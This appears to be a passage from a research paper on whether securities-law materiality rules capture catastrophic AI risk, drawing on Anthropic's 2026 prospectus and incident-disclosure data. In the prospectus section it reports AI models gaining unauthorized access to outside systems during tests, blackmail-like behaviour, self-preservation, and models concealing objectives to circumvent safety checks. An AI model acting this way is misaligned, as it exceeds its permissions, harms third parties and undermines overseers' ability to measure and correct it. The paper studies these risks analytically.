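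Many AI dangers never reach this sorting stage. Until something happens that could give rise to a claim, the possibility that a model will cause a disaster is a general business risk, for which ASC 450 requires neither a recorded loss nor a note. Even after a harmful event, the company may be able to stay silent if the victims don't know they have a claim. For example, a lab might discover that its coding agent has put the same security flaw into the software of 1,000 customers, none of whom has noticed. Keeping the flaw secret makes a claim less likely, and the lab need not disclose a possible loss unless it is probable that someone will make a claim and at least reasonably possible that the claim will succeed.

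Item 303, the rule at issue in *Macquarie*, covers management's discussion and analysis, the part of a report where managers explain the company's results and finances. Under SEC guidance, Item 303's "reasonably likely" standard for known trends is lower than "more likely than not" but higher than "remote".

Guidance from 1989 sets out a two-step test for disclosing a known event. Managers first ask whether the event is reasonably likely to happen, and if they conclude that it isn't, they don't have to disclose it. If they can't reach that conclusion, they must assume the event will happen and disclose it, unless they determine that a material effect is not reasonably likely.

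The second step suits AI risks well because nobody knows how likely many of them are. If a lab knows its model can break into banks' systems but cannot say whether a serious attack is reasonably likely, it must assess the consequences as if the attack were coming. It can stop after the first step if it confidently calls the attack unlikely. Labs therefore have an incentive to be confident, though managers are supposed to judge the likelihood objectively and could have to defend their judgment to the SEC.

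### What the percentages mean for Anthropic

The dollar amount of a percentage cut-off depends heavily on the base used, as Anthropic's figures show. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge.

Anthropic's market value has risen quickly. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) gave a valuation of $965 billion in June. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading on November 19. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower figure, probably because it counted fewer shares. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares, as do the price range and valuation reported before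 the offering in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026).

| Measure | Amount | 5% of that amount | $1 billion of damage as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, third quarter | $567 million | $28 million | 176% |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $850 million | 5.9% |
| Net loss, third quarter | $23.3 billion | $1.2 billion | 4.3% |
| Market value, June 2026 | $965 billion | $48 billion | 0.10% |
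| Market value, November 19, 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $88 billion | 0.06% |

No rule requires Anthropic to disclose an accident costing it more than $850 million or allows it to hide one that costs less. The 5% rule of thumb is for accounting errors, and auditors who measure against revenue often use a smaller percentage. At 1%, the threshold would be $170 million. Still, a finance department has these figures available when it decides whether something is big enough to matter.

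Damage of $1 billion looks important relative to quarterly revenue but tiny to a shareholder. Anthropic's market value fell by about $260 billion between the opening and closing prices on November 19, and a further $1 billion loss would have been hard to notice. The table also assumes that Anthropic pays for all the damage. If the victims bear the cost, the company's loss could be close to zero.

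A cut-off relative to size allows the largest companies to omit the largest absolute harms. For a startup with quarterly revenue of $20 million, a 5% cut-off is $1 million, while for Anthropic it is $850 million. An accident that costs $500 million would ruin the startup but fall below Anthropic's cut-off. A cut-off based on company value also moves with the share price. Between June and November, 5% of Anthropic's value rose by about $40 billion, a change unrelated to how much harm its models could cause. Qualitative factors can still make a smaller loss material, but someone at the company has to decide that they apply.

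### The case for fixed numbers

Investors can compare companies more easily when all report the same items. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) cites research linking comparable disclosures to lower information-processing costs and more accurate analyst forecasts. Numerical thresholds are also easy to apply. A clerk can check whether a fine exceeds $300,000, whereas judging what a reasonable investor would consider important may take several lawyers. A company also has fewer excuses for missing a clear numerical trigger than for misjudging materiality.

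The same committee, a research group whose funders include corporations, nevertheless wants companies to be free to omit anything immaterial. It points out that most of the more than 100 items in Regulation S-K apply whether or not the information is material, which adds cost and makes it harder for investors to find what they need. It expects market discipline and SEC enforcement to prevent serious omissions. That expectation is plausible for facts that move share prices, but much less so for harms that cost investors nothing.

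Fixed numbers also go out of date, as the environmental threshold did over almost four decades. They also encourage companies to stay just below the line, as Levitt complained, though this is mainly a problem when falling below the line excuses a company from disclosing. A company below the $300,000 environmental trigger, however, must still disclose a case that is material for other reasons. Because the trigger is an absolute amount, it also applies to a trillion-dollar company almost exactly as it does to a small one. A trigger of this kind would suit AI harms better than a percentage of revenue or market value.

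But a dollar trigger works only for events that can be given a dollar amount. A fine has one, and a lawsuit usually does. A test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has none, and any estimate of the damage would depend on who obtained the model and what they did with it.

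## Why low-probability catastrophes defeat the investor tests

Even if a lab could reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and the damage in dollars, a test based on investors' losses would still tend to leave the catastrophe out, because shareholders would bear only a small part of the damage. Counting all the damage instead would make almost any risk look material.

### The ceiling on shareholders' losses

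Let p be the probability of the catastrophe in a given year, H the harm it would do in dollars, and E the company's equity value, meaning what all its shares are worth together. Under limited liability, shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts out of their own pockets. The worst that can happen to them is that their shares become worthless. If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, its shareholders' expected loss for the year would be:

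p × min(H, E)

Here min(H, E) means whichever of the two is smaller. Dividing by E gives the loss as a share of the company's value:

p × min(H, E) ÷ E ≤ p

Since min(H, E) never exceeds E, the expected loss never exceeds a fraction p of the company's value. A 5% threshold applied to this loss therefore excludes every catastrophe with a yearly probability below 5%, however much harm it would do.

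Take a company worth $1 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth in June 2026, and a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.1%.

| Harm (H) | Shareholders' expected loss | Loss as a share of E | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.01% | $0.1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion |

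The shareholders' expected loss stops growing once the harm reaches $1 trillion, but larger harms are conceivable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, and $100 trillion is less than the world economy produces in a year.

An expected loss of 0.1% would be hard to notice in a share price. Anthropic's shares fell from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close on their first day of trading, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), and 0.1% of the closing price is about 10 cents. If a lab learned that the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm rather than $10 trillion, society's expected loss would rise by $90 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss would not change.

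The ceiling does not depend on the details of the formula. An accident might wipe out the company even if it owed the victims little, for example because a government shut it down, but shareholders still couldn't lose more than E. If investors look further ahead than one year, the ceiling is the probability over the whole period, which at 0.1% a year takes 52 years to pass 5%.

### How a large enough harm swamps the test

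The obvious fix is to remove the cap and count the full expected harm, p × H. For the same company, a 5% threshold is $50 billion. The table gives the lowest yearly probability at which the expected harm reaches that amount.

| Harm (H) | Lowest probability with the cap | Lowest probability without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5% | 5% |
| $10 trillion | 5% | 0.5% |
| $100 trillion | 5% | 0.05% |
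| $80 quadrillion | 5% | 0.00006% |

The last row represents human extinction, with each of 8 billion lives valued at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies use when they assess safety rules. Without the cap, extinction passes the test at a yearly probability of about 1 in 1.6 million. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further, and there is no obvious point at which to stop counting them.

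No lab could show that a new model adds less than that to the risk of extinction, so every model release would be material. Arguably, so would many smaller decisions, such as buying more chips or hiring a well-known researcher. The test would no longer separate material facts from immaterial ones. A lab that reported all of this would bury its readers in trivia, which the Supreme Court wanted to avoid in *TSC*.

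A fixed upper limit on H would prevent this, but whoever chose the limit would largely decide what is material. At a yearly probability of 0.1%, a catastrophe fails the uncapped test if H is $10 trillion and passes it if H is $100 trillion.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The probability is no easier to estimate than the harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has put it below 0.01%. For the trillion-dollar company, the shareholders' expected loss would be $200 billion at 20% and $100 million at 0.01%. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and rarely come with a method. Even so, a lab's lawyers could find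 a respected expert to support almost any answer they wanted.

More data might not settle the matter. Weitzman (2009) explains why in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* by distinguishing thin tails from fat ones. The tail is the part of a probability distribution that covers extreme outcomes. As outcomes get worse, probabilities fall at least exponentially in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat one.

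Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI accidents do more than $1 billion of damage. With a thin tail, each further $1 billion might cut the probability by a factor of ten, so the chance of more than $10 billion of damage would be 1 in 10 billion. With a fat tail, each tenfold increase in damage might cut the probability by a factor of ten. The chance of more than $10 billion would then be 1%, and the chance of more than $1 trillion would be 0.01%.

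In this fat-tailed case, damage of $1–10 billion and damage of $10–100 trillion each add about $230 million to the yearly expected loss, so the total depends on the largest damage the calculation includes. A century of records would probably include about ten years with more than $1 billion of damage and none with more than $1 trillion, so nobody could use them to measure how likely the worst cases are.

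Weitzman's dismal theorem concerns fat-tailed risks with no known limit on the damage. If people dislike risk, the standard economic calculation gives no finite answer for these risks, because the expected value of a little extra consumption in the future becomes infinite. To get a finite answer, an economist has to assume a limit on how bad things can get, which in effect puts a value on the survival of civilization. The answer remains very sensitive to that value, however much data there is. In one of Weitzman's examples, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a life-ending catastrophe with a probability of about 0.5%.

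Analysts often avoid the problem by ignoring outcomes below some minimum probability, a practice Weitzman calls "arbitrary and problematic". A 5% threshold on shareholders' losses has the same effect, and 5% is a high minimum. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner acting for society as a whole, who would accept a one-time risk of extinction only below 0.28%, though that figure depends on contestable assumptions about what survival is worth.

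Weitzman acknowledged that his argument, taken too literally, might "freeze all progress", and he did not give every imaginable disaster equal weight. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and past collisions, so they can be fairly confident that a large impact is extremely unlikely. AI has no comparable record. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers whose worst case might match that of climate change, though in 2009 he considered climate change much more pressing. He recommended judging case by case how far existing knowledge rules out the extremes. For a frontier lab, that means examining the evidence behind a low probability, which a single expected-loss figure does not show.

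### Harms that no company can pay for

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000.

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm H. Society is best off when the company minimizes x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral company whose assets E are less than H will instead minimize x + p(x)E, so it spends too little on safety. It may also take on projects it should avoid, such as a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage when its owner has only $100 million to lose.

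For the trillion-dollar company, a safeguard that removed a 0.1% yearly risk of $10 trillion in harm would be worth up to $10 billion a year to society but only $1 billion to shareholders. If the safeguard cost $3 billion a year, managers who considered only the shareholders' money would not buy it. For the same reason, investors would have little financial interest in asking whether the company had bought it.

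The problem is less severe under negligence law, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Avoiding all liability is a strong incentive, so a company may take proper care even if its assets are somewhat less than the harm it could cause. In Shavell's model, this incentive fails once the assets are small enough.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that this is the AI industry's main problem. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The race for market share may influence them more. At the time, Trout thought that a $20 billion bill could bankrupt several AI startups but not the largest technology companies. Anthropic has since grown so much that $20 billion is about 1% of its value. But Trout's argument is limited to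 $20 billion accidents, and no company could pay for $10 trillion of harm.

Insurance could in principle make investors notice such a risk by charging a yearly premium for it, but nobody sells enough cover. Full cover for a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm would cost at least $10 billion a year, about 15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Trout estimates that even companies with several large policies have no more than $20 billion of cover in total, and regards existential risks as commercially uninsurable. At the same probability, the expected loss on $20 billion of cover is $20 million a year, which few shareholders would notice.

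A company may not want full cover anyway. In Shavell's $30,000 example, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the buyer would never have to bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't.

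Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. They think that coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030, but that only governments can insure some of the largest risks. They cite the American system for nuclear accidents, in which insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that capping the industry's liability does not limit the damage. A similar cap for AI would reduce what shareholders could lose and give them less reason to ask about the risk, unless the government demanded premiums or disclosures in return.

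Catastrophe bonds might put a market price on the risk. Buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest rate reflects how likely they think the disaster is. Trout and colleagues caution that frontier labs know far more about their models than any buyer would, and that someone would have to do a costly assessment before a lab could issue the bonds. Buyers would therefore need much of the information that the market price was supposed to provide.

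### What a share price means after extinction

Human extinction raises a further problem. The reasonable investor is deciding whether to buy, sell or hold, but selling a lab's shares would not protect anyone from extinction, since money in any other investment would be just as useless afterward.

*AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026) asks who could sue after AI caused human extinction, and notes that investment risk only makes sense if people can still invest. A quick search of company filings found warnings that some uses of AI may have broad effects on society, but the companies presented these effects as risks to their reputations. The warnings fit the investor test only because they describe harm to the company instead of harm to humanity.

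Share prices would also be a poor guide to the danger. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models share prices in a world where AI might suddenly become vastly more productive. Its formula multiplies the payoffs after the advance by 1 − ξ, where ξ is the chance that the advance ends in extinction, because shares pay nothing if it does. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from a short outline.

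In the same model, the risk of an upheaval that people survive can raise the price of AI shares. Investors who fear losing their incomes to AI buy the shares as partial protection, because AI companies would prosper if that happened. If the chance of an upheaval is 1% in each period, AI shares have roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. A higher risk of extinction narrows this gap. The model is too simple to explain actual prices, but it shows how shareholders could gain from news that is bad for most people.

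Professional investors seem largely unconcerned about extinction. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that an S&P analyst answered "No" when asked whether they cared about an AI apocalypse. Axios also reports that a model powerful enough to be that dangerous counts, if anything, in the company's favor.

There is still a case for disclosure. Ervine points out that extinction is the worst risk of all, and that the heads of these companies have discussed it in public. It would seem strange for a prospectus to promise that AI could transform the world for the better without mentioning that AI could also cause human extinction. Legally, the promise alone might be a half-truth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic did include a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

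Investors bought the shares despite the warning, but under *TSC* their purchases do not prove that the warning was immaterial. Many buyers had probably already heard about the danger.

The half-truth argument is persuasive, but it supports only a general warning. A lab would not have to publish the test results behind the warning or estimate the harm to people who own no shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus. The puzzle is also specific to extinction. After a catastrophe that killed a million people, there would still be share prices and investors who cared about them, though those investors could still lose no more than they had invested.

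### Whether the risk reaches investors in other ways

Someone who argues that harm to others eventually costs the company money could add that smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe, and that their costs alert investors to the danger. Trout and colleagues see AI incidents becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The indirect costs of a shock can also exceed the direct damage. By the estimates they cite, the September 11 attacks destroyed lives and property worth about $56 billion in 2026 dollars, but the total loss was about $150 billion, mostly because frightened consumers changed their behavior.

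This reply works well after an accident has happened. If an accident costs the trillion-dollar company $100 billion, the loss is 10% of its value, and there is no probability to multiply it by. The reply is much weaker before the accident. At a yearly probability of 2%, the expected loss is $2 billion, which is twice shareholders' expected loss from the catastrophe but only 0.2% of the company's value.

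There may also be no warning, because the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself. Even when victims sue, investors mainly learn how much the lab may have to pay, which may have little to do with how close it came to something worse. Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has proposed larger punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the expected loss from the catastrophe that could have followed. Such awards would make near misses much more important to shareholders.

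Another reply is that most large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so they lose money when one company damages the economy. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) illustrates this with the asset manager BlackRock. If BlackRock forced Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, and each company's share price fell by 20%, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares but, by Condon's rough estimate, avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to the rest of its portfolio.

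Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that index funds should concentrate on risks to the whole economy, because owning many companies protects an investor only from the failure of individual ones. Gordon's examples are climate change, financial instability and social instability, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI catastrophe. Condon adds that index funds cannot simply sell a dangerous company's shares, yet they have been among the most vocal in demanding disclosure of climate risks. One explanation is that disclosure puts pressure on companies to do less harm.

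For a diversified owner, the formula becomes p × min(H, W), where W is the value of the whole portfolio. Suppose all listed shares are worth $100 trillion, and a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.1% would destroy $10 trillion of that value. The owners' expected loss is $10 billion, ten times what the lab's own shareholders expect to lose. But that is only 0.01% of the portfolio, and the expected loss can never be more than p × W. Diversified investors therefore have a good reason to pay for safety and information, but a percentage test would still exclude the catastrophe.

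Corporate law is another obstacle, because a lab's directors owe their duties to the lab and not to its shareholders' other investments. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock hold that corporate law has a "single firm focus". Gordon (2023), in *Systematic Stewardship: It's Up to the Shareholders*, replies that law and practice have already moved beyond this, but accepts that institutions and politics currently limit what asset managers can do. The voting record is also discouraging, since highly diversified American fund groups supported resolutions on companies' harm to others less often than similar groups did between 2013 and 2016. Even the value of the most diversified portfolio doesn't reflect harms that never reduce corporate profits.

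Judges would follow *Basic* rather than apply a 5% line, so a court could find a 0.1% risk material, especially if it threatened a lab's main model. This answers the objection to a mechanical cut-off, but magnitude remains capped as long as courts measure it by what an event means for the company and its shareholders. An expected loss of 0.1% is also one twenty-fifth of the value of a first merger conversation in the earlier example, and a court could have found even that immaterial.

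Finally, some people inside the labs put the risk well above 5%. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Trout writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe.

These estimates exceed a 5% threshold only over a long enough period. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and Hinton's 10–20%, which Trout describes as covering three decades, is less than 1% a year. The reasonable-investor test does not specify a period. The estimates could still matter in court, because executives who have publicly named a high figure would struggle to argue that the risk was too remote to mention. This gives executives who have never named a figure a reason to stay silent.

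## What companies have told investors about AI risk

Anthropic's prospectus shows how a frontier lab applied the investor test to its own technology. The company published it on October 26, 2026, the same day it announced that it had filed a registration statement with the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). On November 18 the company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering is now complete.

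Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Mills puts them at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta used when it went public. They would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words, so AI is not the only reason for such length.

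SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing to risk factors. That is at most about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic, and SpaceX's 38 pages also cover the risks of rockets and satellites. OpenAI's draft is confidential, so it can't be compared yet.

### Anthropic's warnings

The broadest warning, from Anthropic, is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this concern even "within our organization". The wording was not a last-minute addition, since The Straits Times (2026) reported it in September, a month before the filing became public, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic also warns that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently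 and at scale without human intervention", because they are misaligned or act to preserve themselves.

Some disclosures describe events that have already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail.

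Reporting the break-ins as past events was legally prudent after the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* rulings. The SEC has brought similar cases, including three that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, which ended in settlements with Altaba, formerly Yahoo ($35 million), Facebook ($100 million) and the publisher Pearson. All three companies had described risks as hypothetical after they had already happened.

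Anthropic's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and the company warns that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The models also write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so misaligned behavior inside the company could damage the work that is supposed to detect it. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related passage about hard-to-find flaws that spread from one generation of models to the next.

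This admission affects the rest of the company's disclosures, because a materiality test assumes that the company knows the relevant facts and only has to decide which ones matter. A lab that can't reliably measure its models' alignment may leave out a material fact because the lab never discovered it.

Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, can cover. This is consistent with Trout's estimate that even well-insured companies have little cover.

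Anthropic also covers harms that others might cause with its models, such as malware and attacks on infrastructure, and says that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, a risk that few other companies mention to investors.

### What the warnings leave out

Mills picked out the filing's most extreme warnings and reported no probability for any of them. Nolan mentions Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate, but as the chief executive's own number, not as part of the risk factors. Item 105 doesn't require companies to give probabilities or rank risks by severity, so a company can present a threat to humanity in the same form as difficulty keeping key staff, which Ortutay also found among Anthropic's risks.

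The probability-magnitude test requires the missing numbers. A warning that AI "could" cause a catastrophe is equally accurate whether the yearly chance is 0.01% or 1%.

Many of the warnings also end with harm to Anthropic. The company describes how flaws could compound across generations of models, then says its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected". After describing safety measures that fail to keep up with capabilities, it mentions regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation. Item 105 encourages this by requiring companies to explain how each risk affects them or their securities.

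Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty changes what directors must consider when making decisions, but not the test for what they must tell investors. However, Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served these wider interests, though by default it need not publish the report.

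Anthropic's shareholders can do little with risk information except decide whether to buy or sell shares. They cannot expect to outvote the founders on most matters, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose a majority of the board.

Not everyone thinks Anthropic warned too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company, to sound like a normal business, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. This complaint is compatible with the record 69,800 words the company wrote about risk, since very few of them may concern existential risk.

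### Why a company about to list warns about so much

The first reason is liability. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for material mistakes in its registration statement, even honest ones. Buyers usually don't have to show that they read the document. Directors, the officers who sign it and the banks that underwrite the offering are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. They all have more reason to ask for another warning than to remove one.

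Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling roughly 980 million shares at $83 each. If an undisclosed safety problem drove the price down to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion. The company could reduce that by proving that something else caused part of the fall. The law also counts only losses below the offering price, so someone who bought at $111.50 on the first morning could claim nothing for the fall to $83.

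The second reason is that the statutory safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Since 1995, it has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, as long as the statements come with meaningful warnings. A company selling shares for the first time has to rely on an older judge-made doctrine, under which a forecast can become immaterial if specific enough warnings surround it.

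The best-known example is a 1993 ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, on bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus contained a statement of belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. When it did not, investors sued. A general disclaimer would not have been enough to defeat their claim, but the prospectus also contained detailed warnings about this particular casino, including its lack of any operating history, so the court ruled against them.

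The doctrine gives a lab's lawyers a reason to write long and specific warnings. If Anthropic tells investors that it expects to develop powerful AI safely, each tailored warning makes it harder to argue later that a reasonable investor took the statement as a promise. But the doctrine protects only statements about the future, so it would not excuse a false description of a test the lab has already run.

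Third, a prospectus must be consistent with the company's other statements. Before the filing, the news site The State of AI pointed out that discussing existential risk had carried little downside for Anthropic, because it helped set the company apart from competitors. Once directors and officers had to sign a description of the same risk, every earlier statement could become evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had just written that it does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A prospectus that expressed confidence about such a plan would have been easy to attack.

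The company's safety reports are harder to reconcile with its warnings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The company also considers it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Two months later, the company told investors that it may become worse at measuring alignment.

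The two documents do not strictly contradict each other. The risk report assesses particular models, while the prospectus also covers models that Anthropic has yet to build. Anthropic also lists limitations in the risk report, including the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than it believes. Still, after an accident, investors would quote the reassuring risk report and ask why Anthropic had called the risk low. Anthropic would cite the alarming prospectus in its defense. Its position would be much weaker if it had put the reassurances in the prospectus and the warnings in the risk report.

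In *Omnicare* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. A lab that wrote "we believe the risk is low" might therefore have to explain its tests and mention serious internal disagreement, which makes it much safer to write that something could happen.

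Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodies the risk factors of an imaginary lab, whose management calls the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". No real lawyer would approve that wording, because it reveals what management concluded about the risk, which is what a reader would most want to know.

A long risk section is weak evidence that a lab regards every item in it as material. A lab's incentives change after the offering because Section 11 does not apply to annual and quarterly reports on their own, and the statutory safe harbor becomes available for many forecasts. Anthropic's later reports will show how many of the warnings it keeps and whether it updates them.

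### Which AI harms reach company filings

The best evidence on companies that were already listed comes from Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of incidents and filings. Of the 9,001 AI incidents in their collection, 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies: 3,334 annual reports, 7,604 quarterly reports and 7,291 current reports. For 1,901 incidents, they had suitable filings from before and after.

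Researchers sorted incidents and risk factors into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each incident, they checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. They then checked the company's next annual or quarterly report and any current report about the incident.

| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
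| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed at either point. The figures of 67% for system failures and 2% for social system harms come from the same comparison. The researchers classed as missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

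Disclosure has improved since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of incidents without a disclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because incidents with a disclosed risk type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while the number without one stayed at about 25 to 35 a quarter.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of harm.

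| Kind of harm | Missed in the earlier period | Missed in the later period |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies seem to add warnings when AI is in the news, and seldom because of their own accidents. The share of the companies studied that disclosed some kind of AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies began to disclose a new risk type on 972 occasions, 94% of them in 2023 or later. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season to begin after ChatGPT had been out for a full year. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous 12 months.

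Eight large companies accounted for 87% of the incidents whose risk type had been disclosed. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type before 93% of its incidents, because it has warned about crashes involving its driver-assistance features since 2016. Meta had done so before 41% of its incidents. Companies also disclosed the relevant type more often for AI systems they supplied to others (58%) than for systems they only used (24%). A bank that uses another company's chatbot, for example, may think its general warnings about defective products are enough.

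Companies almost never tell investors about particular incidents. They reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, 27 of them in current reports. The 7,291 current reports contained 9,974 passages that mentioned AI, of which 231 disclosed an AI risk. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Samir Chincholikar and Robin Chawla, 2026), which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, traced AI incidents into later SEC filings and reached a similar result, finding a specific disclosure for 1.3% of them.

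A company's risk filings may change little after an incident, as Meta's did. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to reset passwords and took over the Instagram accounts of well-known people and brands. Meta's annual report had warned about attacks on AI agents three months earlier. The researchers found that Meta revised the relevant warning after the incident but added nothing about this kind of risk. By comparison, Anthropic's account of its models' four break-ins is unusually specific.

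Saeri and colleagues found similar gaps in 539 public documents outside SEC filings, including annual reports, ethics principles and governance policies. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, concentrated power, or competition that pushes safety aside, which are three of the risks that experts had judged most severe. Anthropic's prospectus touches on all three.

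Anthropic's candor could come from its identity as a safety-minded company or from the stricter liability that applies to a prospectus, and one filing is not enough to tell which. Comparing its risk factors closely with SpaceX's would help, since SpaceX faced the same liability in the same year but had not built its reputation on AI safety.

### How well the findings hold up

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the gap between system failures and social harms could be an accident of which companies had which incidents. If companies with long lists of warnings happened to have more system failures, those failures might look well covered. The researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk in advance for an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms, compared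 with 62% and 1% in the real data.

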